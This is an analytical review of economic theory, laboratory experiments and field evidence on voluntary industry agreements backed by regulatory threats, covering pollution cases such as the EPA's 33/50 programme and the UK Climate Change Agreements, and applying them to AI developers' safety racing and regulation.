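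A retroactive tax, which also covers the year of the failure, solves both problems. If one farmer cuts only 1 unit, the other must cut 3 to meet the target, at a cost of 9. The other farmer would rather cut 2 units for 4 and pay 4 in tax on the missing unit, for a total of 8. Doing nothing is not stable either, because each farmer would owe 16 in tax and either could reduce its total cost to 12 by cutting 2 units. Segerson and Wu prove that with this version of the tax, the only equilibrium is for all farmers to meet the target at the lowest total cost. The regulator never has to impose the tax or study the farms. The same results hold when the threat is to reduce a subsidy.

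Most taxes are not retroactive, as Segerson and Wu acknowledge, and courts may object to penalties for conduct that was lawful at the time. Liability for harm might be more practical. A government could announce in advance that if voluntary measures fail, developers will be liable for damage caused by models they released in the meantime. It would still need a way to decide whether the measures had failed, and AI has no equivalent of a pollution reading from a lake. A shared penalty would also make careful developers pay for careless ones. Suter, Segerson and colleagues later tested related threats in the laboratory.

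### Racing and voluntary commitments

Dawson and Segerson assume that an agreement has little effect on competition for customers, since pollution control is usually a small part of a firm's costs. An AI developer may worry more about losing time. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize, such as control of a market. A safe team pays for precautions and advances at normal speed. An unsafe team advances faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

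In their main example, an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The table gives a team's average earnings per round if an unsafe team has a 50% chance of disaster. It leaves out each round's small costs and benefits.

| | The rival is safe | The rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This team is safe | 50 | 0 |
| This team is unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

A team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but two unsafe teams earn less than two safe ones. At this speed, self-interest leads teams to race unsafely and end up worse off when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams come to choose safety on their own. Below 33%, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones because the extra speed more than makes up for the prizes they lose. Han and colleagues regard punishing unsafe development here as over-regulation.

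A regulator that punished all unsafe teams would need to know the risk in advance to avoid this mistake. Han and colleagues instead let each team offer to commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both teams agree to it. If one team then breaks the commitment, either its rival or an outside institution punishes that team by slowing it down. A team that refuses to commit receives no punishment.

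They then simulate a population of 100 teams that tend to copy the strategies that earn more. Commitments help in two regions. In the middle region, they reduce unsafe racing, especially where punishment alone works badly because it slows the punisher as much as the offender. In the low-risk region, punishing every unsafe team suppresses risks that the teams would benefit from taking, if punishment slows the offender a lot and the punisher little. Commitments avoid this because teams can openly refuse to commit and keep taking those risks.

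Refusing to commit can leave a team worse off even though nobody punishes refusal. The successful committed teams act safely only with a rival that has also committed, and they race unsafely against any that refuses. In the table, a team facing such a rival earns 50 if it commits and 37.5 if it refuses. If the risk were 20%, refusing would earn it 60, so it would refuse. The default route in this model is therefore the rival's behaviour, which may not involve a government.

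This result warrants caution for two reasons. If punishment is too weak, some teams commit and then cheat. More seriously, the model counts only the teams' gains and losses, although an AI disaster could harm many other people. If the public lost as much in each disaster as the unsafe team did, unsafe racing would benefit society only when the risk was below about 17%. The teams would still prefer it at any risk up to 33%, because the public's losses wouldn't reduce their own earnings. Between those two levels, the freedom to refuse would make society worse off, and the strict regulation that Han and colleagues want to avoid could be justified.

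### When a weak rule lowers safety

Developers of general-purpose models also depend on companies that adapt the models for particular uses, such as medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and one of these specialists. The two first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make its model, and the specialist can make it safer. A safer product earns more revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so sharing the work is cheaper.

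If the companies split revenue equally and costs and prices take their simplest values, each company adds 0.25 units of safety and earns 0.1875. The final product has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer knows that the specialist will have to meet this floor, so it adds no safety itself, and its earnings rise to 0.245. The specialist provides all the safety and earns only about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in the same way, and a floor just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, there is always some weak floor on the specialist alone that lowers safety if both companies receive part of the revenue.

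A government negotiating with the general-purpose developer could not use such a rule as a threat, because the developer would earn more under it than without it.

Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies could not achieve this with a simple promise, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, leaving the developer with only 0.125. The developer can foresee this and would not make the investment. The floors make both promises binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

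The companies in this model don't sign an agreement, but an enforceable one with the same terms would presumably work as well. Companies might then join without a threat from the government, as long as the agreement also bound their business partners. All of this depends on customers paying for safety. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company would invest in it voluntarily, so there would be no voluntary investment for a weak floor to reduce.

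### Exit and rivals outside the agreement

No firm in these models can move to another country. Dawson and Segerson fix the number of firms, and Segerson and Wu fix the number of farms. In the race studied by Han and colleagues, a team can refuse to commit but cannot relocate to escape punishment. Laufer and colleagues let either company walk away, but then both earn nothing. That option limits how much work a developer can push onto a specialist, but it does not represent a developer that could sell the same model elsewhere.

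This extension of the five-firm example adds exit, which is not in the published model. Suppose a firm could leave after the government imposed the tax and still earn 80. Two joining firms would no longer be enough for an agreement, because each would earn only 75. Three would have to join, so a moderately attractive exit would reduce free riding. But if a firm could earn more than 96 by leaving, there would be no agreement, because each firm would earn only 96 even if all five joined.

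A developer that stays and signs may lose customers to a rival abroad that has not signed. In the one-firm example, each unit of safety cost the developer 10, and a 50% chance of a rule costing 100 made it willing to accept up to 5 units. If signing also loses it business worth 20, it will accept only up to 3.

| Situation | Most safety the developer will accept |
| --- | --- |
| No rival gains | 5 units |
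| The rival gains if the developer signs, but the rule would also bind the rival | 3 units |
| The rival gains if the developer signs, and would gain equally under the rule | 4 units |

The developer agrees to the least when the rule would also cover its rival, because if it signs alone, it must compete with a rival that isn't bound by the same requirements. A law that applies to everyone who sells in a market may therefore be a weaker threat than one that applies only to domestic companies, although it would do more to make products safer. The authority could offset this by penalising the rival as well for staying outside the agreement. Otherwise, some customers may switch to the rival's less safe product, and the agreement will improve safety less than its terms suggest.

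Racing makes the problem worse. If an agreement required a developer to remain safe even when a foreign rival was unsafe, the developer would earn nothing in the 50% example, but 37.5 if it raced. A clause releasing the developer from this commitment would make signing more attractive, but the commitment would then lapse whenever such a rival appeared.

### How far the numbers can guide policy

These payoffs are assumptions, and changing them can reverse a recommendation. If an unsafe team were 3 times as fast as a safe one instead of 1.5 times, both teams would do better by racing unsafely whenever the risk of disaster was below 67%, up from 33%. At a 50% risk, where safety was previously the better choice for the two teams, racing would now be better. A regulator would have to know how much precautions slow development and how likely a disaster was, and developers would have a reason to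 exaggerate the delay.

The bargaining models are more useful for finding faults in a proposal than for predicting exact numbers. A government that plans to regulate only the companies that adapt AI models can ask whether the original developers would respond by doing less safety work, even if it does not believe that safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.49.

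## Laboratory experiments on threats and voluntary compliance

Economists have tested some of these models in experiments with paid subjects. In most of the experiments below, subjects manage imaginary polluting firms and are paid based on the firms' profits. None of the experiments involves AI, and nobody signs an agreement, so they show whether people comply under a threat but not whether they would join an agreement.

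### Six firms with a shared target

*An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2006) tested a version of Segerson and Wu's scheme, in which farmers face a tax only if they miss a shared pollution target. The experiment took place in a laboratory at Cornell University, with subjects who had taken at least one economics class and earned about $20 each. They played in groups of six, with four groups for each of six policies, which makes 144 people, although the paper reports 138. The 2010 article by Suter and colleagues on voluntary-threat approaches is the journal version of this work.

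A subject who emitted 20 units of pollution earned 75,000 tokens a round, worth a little over a dollar. Each further unit cut reduced these earnings by more than the last. The group's target was 72 units, down from 120. The cheapest way to meet it was for everyone to emit 12 units, which cost each subject 6,656 tokens, or about ten cents. Subjects gained nothing from cleaner water, and in five opening rounds without a policy they emitted about 20 units each.

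Each group then played 18 rounds under one policy. Two of the policies were plain taxes. Every subject paid 2,500 tokens for each unit of the group's total above a cutoff, which was 72 units under one tax and 50 under the other.

Under the other four policies, the group could first try to meet the 72-unit target voluntarily. If it succeeded, nobody paid tax and the group had the same choice in the next round. If it missed, even by one unit, the tax applied for three rounds before the group got another chance. The threatened tax took three forms:

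- With a cutoff of 66, a group that met the target during the tax rounds would still pay for 6 units, which cost each subject 15,000 tokens a round.
- With a cutoff of 50, it would pay for 22 units, or 55,000 tokens each.
- With a moving cutoff, the tax became harsher the further the group had missed. Each unit above 72 in the voluntary round lowered the cutoff by one unit.

In the fourth policy, the cutoff was 50 and the subjects could talk for up to five minutes before four of the rounds. They could not threaten or pay each other, and their promises were not binding.

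| Policy | Groups that ever met the target voluntarily | Average number of rounds, out of 18, in which they did | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain tax, cutoff 72 | does not apply | does not apply | 82% |
| Plain tax, cutoff 50 | does not apply | does not apply | 64% |
| Threat, cutoff 66 | 1 of 4 | 1.5 | 80% |
| Threat, cutoff 50 | 2 of 4 | 5.75 | 75% |
| Threat, moving cutoff | 1 of 4 | 3.5 | 82% |
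| Threat, cutoff 50, with talking | 4 of 4 | 17 | 98% |

Efficiency here is 0% if nobody cuts pollution and 100% if the group achieves the best possible balance between the firms' earnings and the damage from pollution.

### Why most groups failed

Eight of the 12 groups that could not talk never met the target voluntarily, and only two met it in most rounds. The threat did persuade most individuals. In the first round under a threat, 58 of the 72 subjects in these groups emitted 12 units or fewer. But a group needs almost everyone to comply. If each of six people has an 80% chance of complying, all six will comply only about 26% of the time. Others can cut more to make up for someone who does not comply, but without talking they don't know how much more.

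Failure also tended to continue. With the cutoff at 66, subjects' average emissions in the voluntary rounds rose from 14.8 units in the first half of the game to 17.3 in the second. Suter and colleagues attribute this to subjects becoming convinced that others would not do their share.

A subject who believes this has good reason to give up. The group must cut 48 units and one person can cut at most 20, so if the other five do nothing, the sixth cannot prevent the tax and may as well save the money. There are therefore at least two equilibria, one in which everyone complies and one in which nobody does. Raising the tax makes the second equilibrium more costly but does not remove it.

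The moving cutoff removes the incentive to do nothing when others do nothing. Each unit a subject cuts in a failed voluntary round saves that subject 7,500 tokens over the three tax rounds. By the paper's equations, a subject who expected the others to do nothing would do best by cutting about 14 units, more than the fair share of 8. Yet only one of the four groups with a moving cutoff met the target. That group missed at first and then succeeded in 14 rounds, and it was the only group without communication to recover after a failure.

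So pessimism about others cannot fully explain the results. Suter and colleagues suspect that many of those who cut too little in the first round had misunderstood the payoffs. They cite a small side experiment in which each person had a separate target, so nobody depended on anyone else, and two of the eight subjects still failed to comply in the first round. Eight people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that individual threats, which in theory remove the coordination problem, would not make every subject comply immediately.

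Talking almost eliminated failures to meet the target. The four groups that could talk missed it only once in total, when a subject typed the wrong number and apologised at the next discussion. A subject who expected the others to keep their promises had little reason to cheat, because if the group missed the target, the cheater would be taxed too.

The theory also allows for free riding when the cutoff is 50. In the groups that could not talk, free riding occurred in only one of the 23 rounds in which they met the target.

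A few AI developers could talk to each other more easily than the farmers around a lake, although competition law may limit what rivals can agree on. The developers would also have conflicting interests that these subjects lacked, because the subjects all had identical costs and did not compete for customers.

### Whether the threat did better than a plain tax

The threats without talking were about as efficient as the plain tax with a cutoff of 72. The efficiency figures include the rounds in which the tax was in force, which weakens this result as evidence for voluntary compliance. A group that missed every chance spent 13 of its 18 rounds paying the tax, so the tax itself produced much of that group's pollution control.

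The 98% result shows that a threat works very well when people can coordinate, but not that it works better than a tax would under the same conditions. The subjects under the plain tax could not talk to each other, and earlier experiments had found that talking makes plain taxes more efficient too.

The plain tax also had faults. With a cutoff of 72, subjects emitted about 13.5 units each instead of 12. With a cutoff of 50, they emitted only about 10, because cutting more than the target required also reduced everyone's tax bill. Groups that had failed to comply voluntarily also cut more than required when the 50-unit tax took effect. The punishment therefore cost them less than the researchers had intended, which may have weakened the threat.

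### Losing a subsidy and buying protection

Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer, in *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, replaced the tax with the loss of a benefit. Their 156 subjects, undergraduates at the University of Delaware, played firms in groups of six. They could not talk to each other and earned about $32 on average. Each firm received a subsidy of 400 experimental dollars a round and could earn up to 400 more from production. A firm earned the most by emitting 6 units, but the best outcome for society was 3 units per firm, or 18 for the group.

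Every group played five rounds with no policy and five under each of three policies. Under the tax, each firm paid 52 for every unit above 18. Under the subsidy policy, each firm lost 52 of its subsidy per unit until the subsidy was gone. The third policy was the same as the second, except that a firm could protect its subsidy by paying 150 for cleaner technology that halved its emissions.

| Policy | Group pollution (target 18) | Firms buying the technology | Efficiency |
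| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.2 | 3% | 6% |
| Tax | 19.5 | 9% | 75% |
| Loss of subsidy | 19.7 | 7% | 77% |
| Loss of subsidy, with protection for sale | 20.0 | 50% | 38% |

Losing the subsidy worked as well as the tax, even though it too has a bad equilibrium. If every firm emits 6 units, the group is so far above the target that it loses the whole subsidy, and no firm can recover any of it by cutting its own pollution. The Delaware groups mostly avoided this outcome, while most of the Cornell groups that could not talk failed. One likely reason is that the penalty grew gradually with the size of the miss. A Delaware group that missed the target by one unit lost 52 per firm, while a Cornell group that did so faced three rounds of tax. The Delaware penalty also applied in the same round, so the experiment tested a penalty already in force, not one held in reserve.

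When Palm-Forster and colleagues offered firms a technology that protected them, firms bought it far more often than the theory predicted. A firm could reach 3 units by cutting production, which cost 90, or by buying the technology, which cost 150. If all the firms had trusted each other to meet the target, none would have paid the extra 60. Firms paid it in half of their choices, so the group achieved about the same pollution at a much higher cost.

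This option is closer to a safe harbour than to exit, because a firm escapes the group penalty by meeting a verifiable standard. The result suggests that companies might pay a lot to avoid depending on their competitors' behaviour. It also shows a risk in a safe harbour that prescribes a method, since companies may adopt that method even when they could achieve the same safety more cheaply.

### When the authority cannot see what the industry has done

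A threat also depends on the authority learning whether the industry has complied before deciding how to respond. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, studied this with 216 subjects in Prague. Half played an industry body that polices its own members, and half played a government that can inspect the members itself. Each subject kept the same role for ten rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The table shows the payoffs in the main version, with the industry body's payoff first.

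| | Government inspects nobody | Government inspects some | Government inspects many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry body inspects nobody | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Industry body inspects some | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| Industry body inspects many | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

Suppose the industry body moves first and the government sees its choice. If the body inspects many members, the government's best response is to inspect nobody, and the body earns 11. If the body inspects nobody, the government will inspect many, and the body earns 8. The threat of government inspection therefore makes the industry police itself.

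If both sides choose at the same time, the government cannot reward the industry body for inspecting. The only equilibrium is for the body to do nothing and the government to do all the work, which leaves both worse off, with payoffs of 8 and 6 instead of 11 and 13. In the last few rounds, about 75% to 85% of pairs reached this equilibrium. Two other versions, one with different payoffs and one with more choices, gave similar results.

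Van Koten reports that an earlier companion experiment, in which the industry body moved first, confirmed that the threat worked. His paper is inconsistent about the order of moves in that experiment, so the contrast between the two experiments is less certain than the result for simultaneous choices.

AI developers could create the same problem by announcing safety tests that an authority can verify only after a model's release. Van Koten's remedy is for the government to check that the industry body does what it announced, which may take less effort than inspecting every member.

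### Leaving the regulated group

No published experiment appears to combine a regulatory threat with the option of relocating or withdrawing from the market. Subjects at Cornell and Delaware had to stay in their groups, and even a Delaware firm that bought protection remained in the market.

An experiment based on the Cornell payoffs could let subjects leave once the tax began and earn 40,000 tokens a round elsewhere. If the group met the target during the tax rounds, a subject who stayed would earn about 53,000 tokens with a cutoff of 66, but only about 13,000 with a cutoff of 50. Only the harsher tax, with the cutoff of 50, would therefore drive subjects out. Researchers could test whether subjects who can leave still comply voluntarily, and whether a person playing the regulator would still impose the harsher tax.

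### From students to companies

In the Cornell experiment, the tax took effect automatically whenever a group missed the target. Segerson and Wu's theory likewise assumes a credible threat. The experiment therefore tests how participants respond to a penalty that is certain and that the researchers have explained to them, but not whether an authority would impose it. In a group that always missed the target, the tax had to take effect five times in 18 rounds, and a real authority might give up after the first attempt.

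The subjects also could not lobby against the tax or challenge it in court, as a large company could. But a company would probably make fewer mistakes about its own payoffs than a subject with ten cents at stake. The subjects' confusion at Cornell may therefore make threats look less effective than they would be against companies, while their inability to lobby or sue makes threats look more effective.

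In *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013) had 160 undergraduates at the University of Tennessee play firms facing a pollution tax. The tax rate rose when pollution exceeded a standard and fell when it was below, so firms could cut more than necessary in one round to get a lower rate later. The groups met the standard on average in the later rounds, but their final tax rates varied a lot with the design of the policy. Vossler and colleagues found that a mixture of short-sighted players and strategic players, who tried to influence future rates, best explained these results.

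They describe laboratory work as a source of "qualitative evidence" about policies, a phrase they take from other economists. On that view, the Cornell results are a reason to expect that communication will help firms meet a shared target, but not that firms can reach 98% efficiency outside the laboratory.

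## Field studies of environmental agreements

Governments have made environmental agreements with companies for decades, so researchers can compare what companies promised with what their factories later emitted. In her 2018 review of the theory and evidence, Segerson treats regulatory threats separately from financial rewards because threats raise problems that rewards do not. Real schemes often mix the two, as when a tax discount for signatories both rewards joining and penalises refusal.

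Some of the evidence also comes from schemes with no explicit threat. Segerson, for example, cites Khanna and Damon (1999), *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, on the value of a strong threat. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran that programme and officially promised that companies could refuse without consequences.

### Who joined the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA's 33/50 program began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene and lead compounds, from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA set these goals itself, so 33/50 was a public voluntary scheme and not a negotiated agreement. But each participant filed its own reduction plan, and more than 82% of the plans contained specific targets. The EPA could not enforce the targets, and companies could drop out without penalty.

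The EPA invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 (about 13%) joined. The participants included many of the largest polluters and accounted for 59% of releases in 1990.

The EPA said it would not give extra scrutiny to companies that refused to join or relax enforcement for those that joined. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) tested whether participants nevertheless received lighter treatment, and whether companies joined to get it. They studied 325 manufacturing companies, about half of which had joined in 1991.

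In 1989 and 1990, inspectors visited each future participant's plants an average of 13.5 times and each non-participant's 2.6 times. Government agencies had taken enforcement action, which ranges from a notice of violation to criminal charges, against 42% of participants and 10% of non-participants. Much of this difference reflects size, since participants had almost seven times as many employees on average. When Innes and Sam controlled for size, releases, industry and other characteristics, an earlier enforcement action still raised the probability of joining by about 12 percentage points. Companies with more inspections were also more likely to join.

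Khanna and Damon studied the chemical industry and found that public recognition and the chance to avoid the costs of liability and mandatory regulation gave companies strong incentives to join. Innes and Sam found no sign that liability law or the hope of attracting green consumers led companies to join, but they found some evidence that companies wanted to avoid boycotts and discourage environmental groups from lobbying for stricter rules.

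### What participants received

Innes and Sam then examined how the authorities treated individual facilities before and after the programme began. The table shows the share of facilities inspected or subject to enforcement action in an average year.

| | Participants, 1989–91 | Participants, 1992–95 | Non-participants, 1989–91 | Non-participants, 1992–95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected at least once | 32.3% | 30.2% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
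| Subject to enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Enforcement increased for both groups, but much more for non-participants. After adjusting for earlier violations, pollution and other differences, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced a facility's inspections by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model, and its probability of facing enforcement action by 44%.

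Companies that refused to join therefore seem to have faced a worse regulatory alternative than the EPA had announced. The evidence that participants joined to avoid it is less direct. Companies with many inspections had the most to gain from lighter treatment, but they also had more contact with regulators and might have joined to improve that relationship without expecting anything specific in return. Participants may also have improved their compliance with the law in ways the data did not capture, which would reduce enforcement action even if regulators did not favour them.

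### Whether the programme reduced pollution

Releases of the 17 chemicals covered by the 33/50 programme fell by more than 52% between 1990 and 1996. Participants cut theirs by 59% and non-participants by 43%. These figures do not show how much the programme achieved, because the companies that joined may have been planning larger cuts anyway. Mazurek reviewed several American voluntary programmes, including 33/50, and concluded that poorly designed evaluations usually made it difficult to attribute environmental changes to the programmes alone.

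Later studies tried to correct for self-selection and reached very different answers.

| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect of joining on releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies that did and did not join | A cut of less than 19% |
| Innes and Sam | Manufacturing companies that did and did not join | A cut of more than 45% |

Innes and Sam's estimate seems high. In their data, participants' releases fell by an average of 50% between 1991 and 1995, while non-participants' fell by 34%, a gap of only 16 or 17 percentage points. The rest of the estimated effect comes from statistical adjustments.

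Measuring releases in toxicity-weighted pounds instead of percentages may have distorted the results. In 1990 the average participant released nearly eight times as much as the average non-participant. If every company had then cut its releases by a third, the average participant's releases would have fallen by 0.30 million weighted pounds and the average non-participant's by 0.04 million, even if the programme had no effect. The model controls for the number of employees and facilities, but its estimate of the programme's effect could still include some of this difference.

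Innes and Sam also found that 70% to 85% of the effect came in 1992, the first full year after these companies joined. Companies may have found cheap cuts quickly once they had to write a plan. But the same pattern would appear if cuts were already under way when they joined, and a statistical correction for self-selection may not fully rule that out.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, compared 126 facilities that had made their own commitments to the EPA with 1,908 others. All belonged to companies that had joined the agreement, and the public credit for a facility's commitment went to its parent company. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by 46% at the facilities with their own commitments and by 43% at the others. The full analysis found no effect from a facility's own commitment.

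This is good evidence that an extra promise without a reward or penalty achieved little, but weaker evidence about the whole programme. If a company responded to 33/50 by ordering cuts at all its plants, releases would fall at plants with and without their own commitments, and the comparison would show no effect.

*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) reached the opposite conclusion. It found that participating facilities cut their releases significantly faster than others, though the effect looked weaker in company-level data. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of the study included facilities whose parent companies had refused to join.

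The programme's targets also gave companies credit for past improvements, because the EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before it sent the first invitations. In Innes and Sam's sample, participants had cut their releases by 18.5% by 1990, while non-participants had cut theirs by 35.5%, already more than the programme's goal for 1992. So participants were not simply the companies closest to the goal, and the EPA could have reported substantial progress even if the programme had changed nothing.

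### The UK Climate Change Agreements

In the UK scheme, the consequence of not joining was much clearer. In 2001 the government introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on energy used by businesses. Eligible industrial sites could get an 80% discount by joining a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for energy use or carbon emissions. The government negotiated the main terms with trade associations, and individual sites then joined. A site that refused paid the full levy, so it did not have to guess whether Parliament would carry out a threat.

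With the discount, a site that owed £100,000 a year under the full levy would owe £20,000, so it would gain from joining an agreement if meeting the target cost less than £80,000 a year. Thousands of sites across dozens of industries joined, which is evidence that the offer was attractive but not that the targets were demanding.

Each site had less reason to free ride because it could lose its own discount. Brau and Carraro (2009), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, cite the British and Danish schemes as examples of authorities treating participants differently from other companies. They argue that such schemes still have a collective side, because the number of polluters negotiating and the size of the cuts they offer influence the final terms.

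Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, used UK production census data to compare plants paying the full levy with plants paying 20% of it. A simple comparison could have been misleading, because plants that expected to meet their targets easily had more reason to join an agreement. They therefore used differences in plants' eligibility for the discount, which made the comparison depend less on which plants wanted to join. *The impacts of the Climate Change Levy on business*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that these differences came from plants' pollution discharges.

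Martin and colleagues found that paying the full levy strongly reduced electricity use and energy intensity, a plant's energy use relative to its output. Plants with agreements therefore saved less energy than they would have under the full levy. They found no statistically significant effect of the full levy on employment, revenue or plant closures.

The agreements weakened the tax incentive to save energy but also gave plants targets to meet. If the full levy is £10 per unit of energy, a plant without an agreement saves £10 in tax for each unit it stops using, while a plant with an agreement saves only £2. A strict enough target could still make the second plant cut its energy use more than the first, but the results suggest that the actual targets were too weak to make up for the lower tax.

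The earlier version describes its estimate as a lower bound on the effect of the discount, because the targets probably reduced energy use at plants with agreements, offsetting some of the difference that the tax rate alone would have made. For judging the agreements, however, the combined effect of discount and target is what matters, since companies received both together.

The finding doesn't mean that the agreements were worse than no policy. If industry would have blocked the levy without the discount, the government may still have achieved more with both than it could have otherwise. But the lack of a detectable effect on jobs or closures weakens the argument that the discount was needed to keep plants open.

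### The carmakers' promise

The UK government applied its default route from the start, whereas the European Commission asked carmakers to act first. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the EU from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 grams by 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission said that it would propose a law if the industry failed to keep these promises.

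New cars sold in 2008 emitted about 154 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average. The industry had therefore made about 70% of the promised cut, although some of this came from customers switching to diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide than similar petrol cars.

The EU carried out its threat in 2009 by adopting a regulation with a target of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, which took effect in stages between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer received its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay a penalty if its average emissions exceeded that target. A company could not avoid the regulation by moving its factories, because it covered cars sold in the EU wherever they were built.

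The carmakers' 1998 promise set no targets for individual companies, so each could free ride on its competitors' cuts. Randall reports an evaluation of Flemish agreements, which concluded that agreements are more likely to work if they define each party's obligations clearly and have a serious enforcement mechanism. The carmakers' promise also lacked a serious enforcement mechanism for individual companies.

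The threat was real, but a carmaker certain in 1998 that failure would lead to legislation would still have had more than a decade before paying any penalty. Bargaining theory predicts that a company in this situation may sign an agreement to gain time.

By 2015 the official average had fallen to about 120 grams, well below the regulation's target. This suggests that binding individual targets worked better than the collective promise, but the comparison has weaknesses. The official figures came from laboratory tests, and the gap between those tests and emissions on the road grew during this period. Fuel prices and technology also changed. And the EU might not have been able to pass the regulation in 1998, in which case the early reductions may have been better than the realistic alternative.

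### Agreements in four countries

*Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2002) examines why some governments use negotiated agreements more than others. Delmas and Terlaak argue that companies need to believe that the authority will not change the rules if they keep an agreement. If the agreement replaces a law, companies also need to believe that the authority will legislate if they break it. An authority that offers more flexible treatment under existing law needs the power to relax that law.

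They compared the political systems of the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France in a set of case studies.

| Country | Voluntary agreements | Usual form | Conditions for negotiated agreements, as rated by Delmas and Terlaak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | About 40, with only one major negotiated agreement | Public schemes that companies can join | Poor |
| Germany | About 90, mostly negotiated | Non-binding industry promises in place of a law | Medium |
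| Netherlands | More than 100 negotiated | Binding contracts, often linked to permits | Good |
| France | About 20 negotiated | Non-binding agreements that prepare for later regulation | Good |

In the United States, the president and the majority in Congress often belong to different parties, so an agency's threat of new legislation may not be credible. The EPA also struggled to offer companies anything in return. Under Project XL, the one major negotiated agreement, a company accepted stricter standards for a site and could choose how to meet them. But Congress had not given the EPA clear authority to relax existing requirements, and citizens could challenge the arrangements in court. The EPA brought outside groups into the talks to avoid lawsuits, which sometimes prolonged negotiations so much that the burden on companies outweighed their gains.

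Divisions within an industry can also prevent an agreement. In 1994 the EPA began talks with American paint manufacturers about reducing fumes from coatings, but the talks failed because the companies were too different to accept a common target. In Germany, by contrast, strong industry associations could negotiate for their members.

The German and French governments could usually rely on parliamentary support if they wanted to replace an agreement with a law. The Dutch parliament approved the national environmental plans that agreements were based on, and the government consulted environmental groups during the process. Those groups were then less likely to challenge the results.

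Delmas and Terlaak's explanation is plausible, but four countries are too few to test it. The countries differ in political structure, business culture and access to courts, so any of these could explain the pattern. The ratings also don't match the number of agreements very well. Delmas and Terlaak rate France's conditions as better than Germany's, but France had less than a quarter as many agreements.

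Another difficulty with the argument is that a government free to pass a law when companies break an agreement can also do so when they keep it. Delmas and Terlaak assume that regulators will not abuse this freedom, because companies would then refuse to sign. But a government that expects to lose the next election may care less about future agreements, and a new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise.

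It is also hard to judge an agreement's ambition from its form. Germany had suitable institutions and many agreements, but Delmas and Terlaak note that most of the targets were not very strict.

The 33/50 results suggest a partial exception to their account of the United States. The EPA could not promise new laws or exemptions from old ones, but regulators could choose which facilities to inspect. An agency with little influence over legislation may therefore still have a credible way to treat participants and non-participants differently.

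### The difficulty of measuring a threat

Researchers had to infer how strongly companies felt threatened, except in the UK, where the levy had a published rate. In the 33/50 studies, they used indirect measures such as past inspections and membership of environmental groups. These measures can give conflicting results. Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join if they operated in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation. Vidovic and Khanna report that Bi and Khanna's earlier study found the opposite for individual facilities.

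A strong environmental movement could explain both results. It makes new regulation more likely, which gives companies a reason to act early, but it may also accuse participants of trying to look greener than they are, which discourages companies from joining. Sierra Club membership reflects both pressures, so it cannot isolate the threat of regulation.

Past enforcement predicts participation more consistently. Vidovic and Khanna cite two studies, besides Innes and Sam's, which found that facilities with more inspections or penalties were more likely to join 33/50. Their own study found that regulatory pressure generally did not predict which facilities joined, but it looked only at facilities whose parent companies had already joined. Companies may respond more to inspectors they already deal with than to legislation that may never pass, although companies with more past inspections also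 differ from others in other ways.

Some threats of regulation can reduce pollution without a voluntary programme. Many of the chemicals in 33/50 were also on a federal list of hazardous air pollutants that the EPA was preparing to regulate. A plant that cut them to prepare for the new rules would make 33/50 look more effective if it had joined and less effective if it had stayed out.

### Joining and results

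The evidence suggests that companies are more likely to join when consequences apply to each one separately. British sites joined in large numbers when refusal meant paying a much higher tax, and companies with more experience of enforcement were more likely to join 33/50. But strong individual consequences are not always necessary. The carmakers' associations signed for almost the whole industry, perhaps because the promise put little direct pressure on any one company.

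The evidence on whether the agreements worked is less encouraging. Economists still disagree about whether 33/50 reduced pollution, and the carmakers missed their target. In the UK, researchers could directly observe the default for firms outside the agreements, and it saved more energy than the agreements did.

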